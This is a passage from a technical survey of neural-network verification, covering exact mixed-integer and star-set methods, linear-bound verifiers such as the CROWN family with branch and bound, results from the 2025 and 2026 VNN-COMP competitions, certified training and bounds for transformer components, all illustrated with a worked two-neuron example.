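When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0.

In the running example h1 needs no binary variable. For h2, the last two inequalities are y ≤ 1.4a and y ≤ x1 − x2 + 3.4(1 − a), and the solver minimizes f = x1 + x2 − 2y + 0.5. It typically begins by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The minimum of that program is −0.3, at (−0.2, 0.8) with a = 0.5 and y = 0.7. The true value of f at this input is 1.1, so the input is not a counterexample, but the negative minimum leaves the property unproved. The solver then fixes a at 0 and at 1, and gets minimums of 1.1 and 0.7. In the worst case k unstable neurons lead to 2^k such cases, but the solver can abandon a branch as soon as its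 linear program settles the question. The solver can also minimize the distance to a wrongly labeled input, which gives the robustness radius directly.

Tight bounds make more neurons stable and strengthen the inequalities for the rest. Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic, which is fast, then tighten the bounds with linear programs only for neurons that still appear unstable. Several earlier encodings used a single constant M in place of both −l and u. With M = 3.4 in the running example, the first linear program gives −1.3 instead of −0.3. On one network that recognizes handwritten digits, replacing the separate bounds with a common M raised the average time per image from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds.

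This may partly explain why Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, did poorly when Katz and colleagues tried it earlier with a very large M. It solved only three of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### Computing the exact set of outputs

A verifier can also compute every output that the permitted inputs produce and check whether any of them is forbidden. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several tools that do this with star sets, among them nnenum and NNV. A star set consists of a polytope and an affine map, and represents all the points that the map produces from the polytope:

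{c + Vα : Pα ≤ q}

The inequalities Pα ≤ q describe the polytope, and c and V describe the map. Applying a layer's weights and biases changes only c and V. At each ReLU neuron, the verifier uses linear programs to find the lowest and highest values of the neuron's coordinate. If the coordinate is never negative, the star stays as it is. If it is never positive, the verifier sets it to zero. If it can have either sign, the verifier splits the star in two, constraining the coordinate to be at least zero in one part, and adding the opposite constraint in the other before setting the coordinate there to zero. After the last layer, the stars together cover exactly the reachable outputs, and one linear program per star can test for overlap with a convex set of forbidden outputs.

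In the running example, the first star is the box. The cut at h2 makes two stars. f takes every value from 1.1 to 5.9 on one and every value from 0.7 to 4.9 on the other, so the reachable outputs are exactly those from 0.7 to 5.9.

Each star also records the inputs it came from, so NNV can return the complete set of counterexamples when a property fails. With a half-width of 1.5, for instance, the inputs with f ≤ 0 form a triangle with corners at (2, 0.5), (2.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.67).

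Different processors can work on different stars, but the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. NNV therefore first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries approximate sets, and computes exact sets only if the approximate ones fail to prove the property.

### What the early exact methods could prove

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The ACAS Xu networks were much larger, and Katz and colleagues often needed many hours:

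| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is close and approaching head-on, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
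| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a mismatch between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

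Reluplex's running time grew quickly with the size of the box. Around one test point, it proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1. It could also prove that any two nearby inputs give similar outputs, by comparing two copies of the network, but only for small networks.

The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues found the robustness radius of digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also gave the first exact figure for the share of test digits that an attacker could get misclassified by changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one network the share was 4.38%, including images it already got wrong. A strong attack had reached 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the share was at most 5.82%.

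That network has 4,804 ReLU neurons, but on average only 121 were unstable per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable neurons on average and took 136 seconds. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the total number of neurons.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the network, which was trained to resist changes to small color photographs, mislabeled 73% of them even without an attack.

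Exact methods are still in use. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu, with 186 problems and a combined time limit of six hours, or under two minutes per problem on average.

### Properties of a whole state space

A property of a controlled system, such as a robot arm, often has to hold for every state in a large domain. Bounds on the pre-activations help less in this case because many neurons are unstable over the domain. But the state may have only a few variables, which can keep the number of regions low enough for a program to check them one by one.

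One such property is safety, meaning that a system starting in a given set of states never enters an unsafe set. Engineers can prove it with a barrier certificate, a function h that is positive or zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. They must also show that the system can never leave the set where h ≥ 0. When h is a ReLU network, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact condition for this last requirement. Suppose the system at state x moves with velocity F(x), and h has gradient w in some region. Then

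w · F(x) ≥ 0

must hold at every point of that region where h = 0. In other words, the motion must not lower h at the boundary. Only regions that contain a piece of the boundary matter.

The function f of the running example can serve as h. Suppose the state moves straight toward the origin, so F(x) = −x. The boundary f = 0 passes through only two of the four wedges. In the right wedge, w is (−1, 3), so w · F(x) = x1 − 3x2, which equals 0.5 wherever f = 0. In the bottom wedge, w is (−2, 2), so w · F(x) = 2x1 − 2x2, which also equals 0.5 on the boundary. Since w · F(x) is positive everywhere on the boundary, the system never leaves the set where f ≥ 0.

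To find the relevant regions, the program takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. From there it follows the boundary from region to region, which reaches all of it if the boundary is connected. For a linear system, checking each region takes one linear program. For a nonlinear system, the program first uses numerical optimization to look for a violation. If it finds none, it calls dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove that none exists. In principle dReal can return an inconclusive answer, but Ren and colleagues proved or refuted all 24 certificates they tested. These were the largest two-layer networks for each system (the results table gives no unit for the times, which are presumably seconds):

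| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 774 |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 22,571 |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 31,113 |

The time needed rises steeply with the number of state variables, and it also rises with the size of the network. For Decay, two layers of 8 neurons took 348, and two layers of 12 took about 90 times as long.

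Hyperlyve, the parallel enumeration program from November 2026, proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point, here the origin. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network to be V and check it in every region. Each region is a bounded polytope on which V is affine, so V has its minimum at a corner, and testing the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. To prove that V decreases, the program must show that w · F(x) is negative throughout the region, where w is the gradient of V and F is the system's dynamics. Since w is constant there, only F can be nonlinear, and the program bounds it on smaller and smaller pieces until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Any counterexamples go back into training, and the cycle repeats until none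 remain.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Regions | Seconds, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKP, a polynomial system, on its larger domain | 2 | 32 | 246 | 19 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 43 |
| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model with ten nodes | 10 | 24 | 107 | 77 |

The researchers also compared Hyperlyve's checking step alone with two general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which treat the whole domain as one problem instead of visiting every region. For the robot arm, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds on a 64-core processor, while the other two ran out of time after an hour, even with a graphics processor. On the Lorenz system, though, Vibecheck was faster, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

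Hyperlyve's check that V decreases leaves out a box of half-width 10⁻⁶ around the origin. V stops decreasing at the origin itself, and limited precision makes it impossible to exclude only that point. The computation therefore shows that V decreases until the system reaches this box, but not that it keeps decreasing all the way to rest. The other stability tools in the comparison leave out regions at least 100 times as wide.

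## Proving properties of larger networks with linear bounds and neuron splitting

Exact methods slow down as the number of unstable neurons grows, and a large network can have more than a thousand. The leading verifiers therefore begin by computing a lower bound on the minimum of f over the permitted inputs, which takes less computation than finding the exact minimum. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it is zero or less, there may be a counterexample, or the bound may be too loose. A verifier that stops there is sound but not complete. To be complete, it has to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one, a strategy known as branch and bound.

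### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives the bounds that take the least computation. It passes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every range with a positive weight and the high end of every range with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of its range with zero.

In the running example, the exact minimum of f on the box of half-width 1.2 around (1, 2) is 0.7. On this box, h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at most 1.4, so f = h1 − 2h2 + 0.5 is at least 0.6 − 2.8 + 0.5 = −1.7. This bound is too loose to prove the property, even though the property is true.

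The bound is loose because h1 returns 0.6 only at (−0.2, 0.8), while h2 returns 1.4 only at (2.2, 0.8). No single input produces both values, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation replaces the exact rules of the network with simpler constraints, which allow every true behavior and some false ones. For an unstable ReLU neuron with output y, whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, the usual choice is three inequalities:

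y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of y against z, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of ReLU runs along the two lower sides. With one triangle for each unstable neuron, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can find the minimum of f under them.

The pre-activation of h2 lies between −3.4 and 1.4, so the upper side of its triangle is the line y = 1.4(z + 3.4)/4.8. The linear program returns −0.3, the same value as the mixed-integer solver's first linear program. The two values match because the four inequalities of the mixed-integer encoding describe exactly this triangle when the binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1.

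The triangle relaxation gives much tighter bounds than intervals, but it still fails here. It also needs a linear-programming solver, which is slow on large networks and runs only slightly faster on a graphics processor.

### CROWN: passing linear bounds backwards

CROWN, a method from 2018, gets similar bounds mostly by multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it as a pass from the output back to the input. At each stage, the program has a lower bound on f that is a weighted sum of one layer's outputs plus a constant. It replaces each output y in that sum as follows:

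- If the neuron is always on, y becomes z. If it is always off, y becomes 0.
- If the neuron is unstable and its weight in the sum is positive, y becomes αz, where α is a number between 0 and 1. This line never lies above the ReLU graph.
- If the neuron is unstable and its weight is negative, y becomes the upper side of the triangle, because a larger y now makes f smaller.

The program then uses the network's weights and biases to write each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats the replacement at that layer and continues back to the input, which gives a single linear bound, f ≥ a·x + c. Over a box of half-width r around x0, the lowest value of this bound is a·x0 + c − r(|a1| + |a2| + …).

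In the running example h1 is always on and h2 has weight −2, so

f ≥ (x1 + x2) − 2 · 1.4(x1 − x2 + 3.4)/4.8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.417x1 + 1.583x2 − 1.483.

At the center of the box this equals 2.1. Subtracting 1.2 × (0.417 + 1.583) = 2.4 gives −0.3, the same as the linear program's result.

CROWN needs l and u for every unstable neuron. In deeper layers, it can find them by treating each neuron's pre-activation as the network's output and running the same backward pass from there.

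The slope α can be chosen separately for each unstable neuron, and any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. An improved version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Because the bound is valid at every step, the program can stop at any time.

Tuning α cannot improve the lower bound in the example. The outgoing weight of h2 is negative, so the lower bound uses only h2's upper line, which does not depend on α. An upper bound on f uses h2's lower line, so α affects it. Setting α = 1 gives f ≤ 10.3, while α = 0 gives f ≤ 5.9, the exact maximum.

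### Splitting a neuron into its two cases

When the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and makes two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so the verifier no longer needs a triangle for it. The verifier then bounds both subproblems, drops any whose bound is above zero, and splits the rest on another neuron.

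A single split, on h2, is enough to prove the property in the running example. The minimum is 1.1 with h2 off and 0.7 with h2 on, the same values the exact check found.

These bounds cover the whole box, although each case allows only part of it. With h2 on, for instance, x1 − x2 has to be at least zero. Ignoring this condition did no harm here, but it can make other bounds much too loose. Suppose the goal is an upper bound on f with h2 on. Over the whole box, the formula for this case, −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5, can reach 10.3. But since x1 − x2 is never negative in this case, adding any non-negative multiple β of it gives another valid upper bound:

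f ≤ −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5 + β(x1 − x2).

With β = 3 the right side is 2x1 + 0.5, which is at most 4.9. That is the exact maximum for this case.

β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, adds a term like this for every split neuron during the backward pass and tunes the multipliers together with α. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with l and u fixed, the bound equals the minimum that the triangle linear program would find under the same splits. The bound can be tighter than the linear program's if α and β are also used to tighten l and u. There would be too many parameters to tune if each neuron's l and u had separate ones, so the neurons in a layer share them.

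The multipliers also help detect contradictory splits. Suppose a subproblem requires h1 to be off, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0. In the box, x1 + x2 is at least 0.6, so the term β(x1 + x2) adds at least 0.6β to a lower bound. That bound rises without limit as β grows, which shows that no input satisfies the subproblem's constraints. In a deep network the contradiction may involve many splits, and CROWN without β can miss it. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete because nothing is left to relax after the program has split every unstable neuron.

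### Choosing the next neuron

The order of the splits strongly affects how many the verifier needs. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Part of the estimate depends on the height of the triangle at z = 0, where the true output is zero, and on the neuron's weight in the bound. For h2 the height is 1.4 × 3.4/4.8, or about 0.99, and the weight doubles it. Another rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds each split would actually give, and picks the best.

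Wang and colleagues tested both rules on networks that classify small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. These are the averages over 100 properties of one network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Method | Seconds | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN bounds without β | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
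| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

The first two rows come from earlier papers, so the times are not strictly comparable. Still, β-CROWN with BaBSR processed about 500 times as many subproblems as the linear programs did, in a tenth of the time. FSB then cut the number of subproblems by more than half.

Splitting also helps when the program has to stop early. On one network for handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1% of the test images. With splitting, β-CROWN proved it for 70.5%, in about 21 seconds per image. Attacks had shown that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation, proved robustness for 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

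For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron. If it splits the running example's box at x1 = 1, CROWN recomputes l and u for each half and gets lower bounds of 0.83 and 0.43, which also proves the property. This approach suits ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, because it has only five inputs. It is less suited to images, which have thousands of inputs, because halving the range of one pixel usually changes little.

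### Cutting planes

A triangle describes one neuron at a time, so a relaxation built from triangles can combine neuron states that never occur together. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality over several neurons that excludes some of these combinations without excluding any real counterexample.

Suppose the search has shown that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 7 both on. In the mixed-integer encoding, this means that the neurons' binary variables satisfy a3 + a7 ≤ 1. Without this inequality, a relaxed solution could set both variables to 0.7. The verifier can add the inequality, called a cut, to all remaining subproblems, including those that have not split either neuron. BICCOS derives cuts from finished subproblems in this way, while GCP-CROWN can use cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

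*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares verification with and without cuts on several networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN, which uses no cuts, proved robustness for 42% of the images. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which add cuts, proved it for 47.5% and 48%, with 53% as the upper limit. The cuts raised the average time per proof from 4 seconds to 9 or 10.

### Clipping the input box

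Every split narrows the set of possible inputs, which also narrows the true range of most neurons. But verifiers usually compute l and u for the hidden layers only once, at the start. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing these bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. A search may involve millions of subproblems. Outdated bounds leave the triangles larger than necessary, so the search needs more splits.

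Clip-and-Verify reuses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. Its faster form, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box to the smallest one containing every input that satisfies a constraint. In the running example, turning h2 on requires x1 ≥ x2. Since x2 is at least 0.8 and x1 is at most 2.2, both inputs must lie between 0.8 and 2.2. The box shrinks to about a third of its area, and the upper bound on f for this case falls from 10.3 to 6.3. The verifier can then use the smaller box to evaluate the linear bounds it has stored for every neuron. In the three-layer example, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

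The slower form, complete clipping, keeps the constraint itself and uses a multiplier to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, as β-CROWN does for the output. With one constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value at which some input's coefficient is zero, so the program can find it without gradient steps. In the upper bound on f above, the coefficients β − 1 and 3 − β are zero at β = 1 and β = 3. The bound is 6.9 at β = 1 and 4.9 at β = 3, so the program keeps 4.9. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this procedure, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

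Clipping can also remove inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. CROWN's bound for the example, 0.417x1 + 1.583x2 − 1.483, is negative only in a small corner of the box, where x1 is at most 0.52 and x2 at most 0.99. In that corner x1 − x2 is negative, so h2 is always off and f is at least 1.1. Clipping therefore proves the property without splitting.

On a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. On ACAS Xu, it reduced the number by 79%. Fewer subproblems do not always save time. On a set of networks for database and video-streaming software, complete clipping left fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,194. For harder problems, though, complete clipping can be necessary. In a test of whether a drone was stable over a particularly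 large set of states, the search timed out after three days both without clipping and with relaxed clipping, but finished in 29 hours with complete clipping.

Cuts and clipping work well together. The table shows how many properties each combination proved on four image benchmarks, and the last column gives the largest number that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
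|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines most of these techniques. It won the annual VNN-COMP competition in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It first used clipping that year.

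It won again in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances settled |
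|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines linear bounds, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered about half as many benchmarks.

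SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows how much the more complicated methods add. It first attacks the network by following gradients toward a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It settled 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more complex methods help mostly with proofs.

The networks in the competition varied enormously in size:

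| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (classifying sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 35 |
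| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. SuperSimple failed completely on the 275-parameter network, probably because the property covers a large set of states. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but some of them allow changes to only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet figures make SuperSimple look worse than it is, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had filtered out properties that CROWN could prove on its own. Even VGG16 has less than a hundredth of the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter language model.

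### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also make verification easier by changing how the network is trained. Certified training reduces the error on each example, as ordinary training does, but also reduces an upper bound on the error over a whole box of inputs around the example. This bound usually comes from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. The resulting networks have tighter bounds, so a verifier needs fewer splits.

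In the running example, changing the output weight of h2 from −2 to −0.5 raises the interval bound from −1.7 to 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.4, so interval arithmetic alone can prove the property. But the change also moves the boundary between the labels. At (2, 0), f rises from −1.5 to 1.5, so the network now misclassifies that point if its correct label is "negative". Certified training often lowers accuracy in this way.

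A program called ReluSplitter does the reverse, rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The competition uses it to make old benchmarks harder.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested how much certified training helps, using six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. This method minimizes a weighted average of the error on an adversarial example and the interval bound on the worst error. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It settled about 95% of the 60,000 properties and timed out on 2,994. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.33% across the networks.

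Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Two of Kaulen's networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs and differ only in width. When each pixel could change by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps, the verifier proved that the narrower network classified 66.0% of the images correctly and robustly, compared with 60.3% for the wider one. But the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts. If every unsettled property were true, the wider network would lead with 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

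Making the networks robust also reduced their accuracy. When each pixel could change by up to 8 steps, the verifier settled almost 99% of the properties, but the two networks trained for this setting classified only about 57% of unaltered images correctly.

Kaulen chose 60 of these properties, including 18 that had timed out at 1,000 seconds, for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

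## Verifying transformers, which have no linear pieces

A verifier can settle any question about a ReLU network in finitely many steps, because splitting a neuron's input range at zero leaves two straight pieces. If the neuron computes GELU instead, the two pieces are curved, and splitting them further produces shorter pieces that are still curved.

Linear bounds also work for smooth functions, because a program can enclose a smooth function between two lines on any bounded interval. Shorter intervals allow tighter bounds, so verifiers for transformers still combine linear bounds with splitting. They need new bounds, though, for smooth activations, softmax and the products inside attention.

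### Bounds for a smooth activation

Suppose GELU replaces ReLU in the running example, and the property is again that f stays above zero on the box of half-width 1.2 around (1, 2). The property is true, since the lowest value of f is about 0.92, at (2.2, 0.8). The pre-activation z of h2 runs from −3.4 to 1.4. On this interval, the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve lies above GELU, which gives the upper bound

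GELU(z) ≤ 0.268(z + 3.4) − 0.001.

For a lower bound, the program can use any tangent that stays below the curve on the whole interval. The tangent at the curve's lowest point is the horizontal line at −0.17, and the tangent at zero is the line z/2.

| z | −3.4 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper line | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| GELU(z) | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
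| Flat tangent | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Tangent at zero | −1.70 | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The tangent point plays the same role as the slope α in α-CROWN, so a program can tune it by gradient ascent.

The neuron h1 now needs bounds too. Its pre-activation is at least 0.6, so with ReLU it was always on and exactly linear, but GELU still curves there. The tangent at 0.6 gives h1 ≥ 0.926z − 0.120, where z is now the pre-activation of h1. Combining this line with the upper line for h2 gives a linear bound on f whose lowest value in the box is at (−0.2, 0.8):

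0.435 − 2 × 0.643 + 0.5 ≈ −0.35.

No other choice of lines gives a better bound, so the verifier has to split. If it splits h2 at zero, GELU is never positive in the lower half, and f is at least 0.94. In the upper half, the line above the curve becomes 0.919z, and f is at least 0.58. These bounds prove the property, but neither is exact, whereas the same split gave the exact minimums of the ReLU network. Moving h1's tangent point from 0.6 to 0.84 raises the upper half's bound from 0.58 to 0.83. Closing the rest of the gap to 0.92 would take more splits.

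A line that joins two points of the GELU curve differs from the curve by at most about 0.1w², where w is the distance between the points along the z axis, so halving an interval cuts this error to about a quarter. If the lowest value of f is above zero, enough splits will prove it, but the number needed depends on how far above zero that value is, which nobody knows beforehand. If the lowest value is exactly zero, the search may never end. The developers of the verifier PyRAT therefore promise completeness only for ReLU networks, as Kaulen and colleagues report.

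### GenBaB: which neuron to split, and where

A ReLU neuron has only one sensible splitting point, but a verifier can split a GELU neuron anywhere, so it has to choose a point as well as a neuron. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the GenBaB framework, which makes both choices and is now included in α,β-CROWN.

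GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, as BaBSR does for ReLU networks. To save computation, it reuses the linear bounds it already has. The running example shows why such an estimate can be good enough. The bound of −0.35 comes from the point (−0.2, 0.8). There, h1's lower line touches the curve, so splitting h1 cannot help. But h2's upper line is at 0.64 and GELU is at −0.16. With the output weight of −2, this error lowers the bound by 1.6 at that point, so h2 is the one to split.

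The midpoint of an interval can be a poor place to split. For h2, the midpoint is z = −1, and splitting there leaves the upper line on the right-hand piece as much as 0.45 above the curve, while splitting at zero leaves a gap of at most 0.17 on either side. The best point depends only on the activation function and the ends of the interval, so GenBaB can optimize the points in advance and read them from a lookup table during the search.

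The same approach works for other curved functions. One benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition uses networks that predict the flow of electricity in a power grid and then check their predictions with sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues. SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits, settled 17.

### Products in attention

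To compute an attention score, a transformer multiplies the entries of a query by those of a key and adds the products. Suppose one entry q lies between q₁ and q₂, and the matching entry k lies between k₁ and k₂. Neither q − q₁ nor k − k₁ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (q − q₁)(k − k₁) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound that is linear in q and k:

qk ≥ q₁k + k₁q − q₁k₁.

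The other pairs of differences give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. Together they are known as McCormick bounds.

If q = x1 + x2 and k = x1 − x2 on the box of half-width 0.4 around (1, 2), then q lies between 2.2 and 3.8, and k between −1.8 and −0.2. Interval arithmetic puts their product between −6.84 and −0.44. The lower bound given earlier becomes 0.4x1 − 4x2 + 3.96, which is at least −5.4 on the box, and the better of the two upper bounds is at most −0.6. These are the exact limits of the product, x1² − x2², on this box. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it does not account for q and k sharing the same inputs.

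*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), an early work on the problem, propagates linear bounds through every operation of a transformer and reports much tighter results than interval arithmetic. It tests the method on sentiment classification, where the verifier has to prove that the correct label keeps a higher score than the runner-up.

Verification of text models usually allows each word's vector to vary within a small ball. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses this formulation and also searches for the largest radius at which the model stays robust. Most points in such a ball correspond to no word, and a synonym's vector may lie far outside it, so a proof for the ball does not show that the model withstands changes of wording.

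Later work has mostly tried to tighten the bounds on products. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters. The first consists of tangents to quadratic bounds on the product. The second interpolates between linear bounds from earlier work, which is valid because a weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. Huang and colleagues verified many robustness properties that existing methods could not, and their bounds' advantage in tightness grew with network depth.

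### Softmax

Softmax turns the scores into weights p₁, p₂, … that sum to one. If the later layers multiply these weights by coefficients c₁, c₂, …, the verifier needs the lowest possible value of c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …, given an interval for each score. Bounding each weight separately ignores the constraint that the weights sum to one.

Suppose there are three tokens, each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the coefficients are −1, 0.5 and 2. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Choosing each weight separately to make its term as small as possible gives a lower bound of −0.576 + 0.078 + 0.311 = −0.19. No scores can produce these weights, because they add up to only 0.89 and softmax weights always add up to 1.

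Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the exact minimum. They write y_j for e^(s_j), so the quantity becomes Σc_j y_j / Σy_j. If all the scores but one stay fixed, this has the form

(c y + A) / (y + D), with derivative (cD − A) / (y + D)².

The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on y, so the lowest value is always at one end of the score's interval. This leaves 2^K combinations of endpoints for K tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi show that the combination with the lowest value gives the tokens with the m smallest coefficients their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for some m from 0 to K, so only K + 1 candidates remain. In the example, their values are 0.5, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.5, so the exact minimum is −0.05.

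No method can find a better bound from the score intervals alone. But the intervals lose information, because the scores depend on the same inputs and may not reach their worst values together. Softmax averages values that depend on those inputs too.

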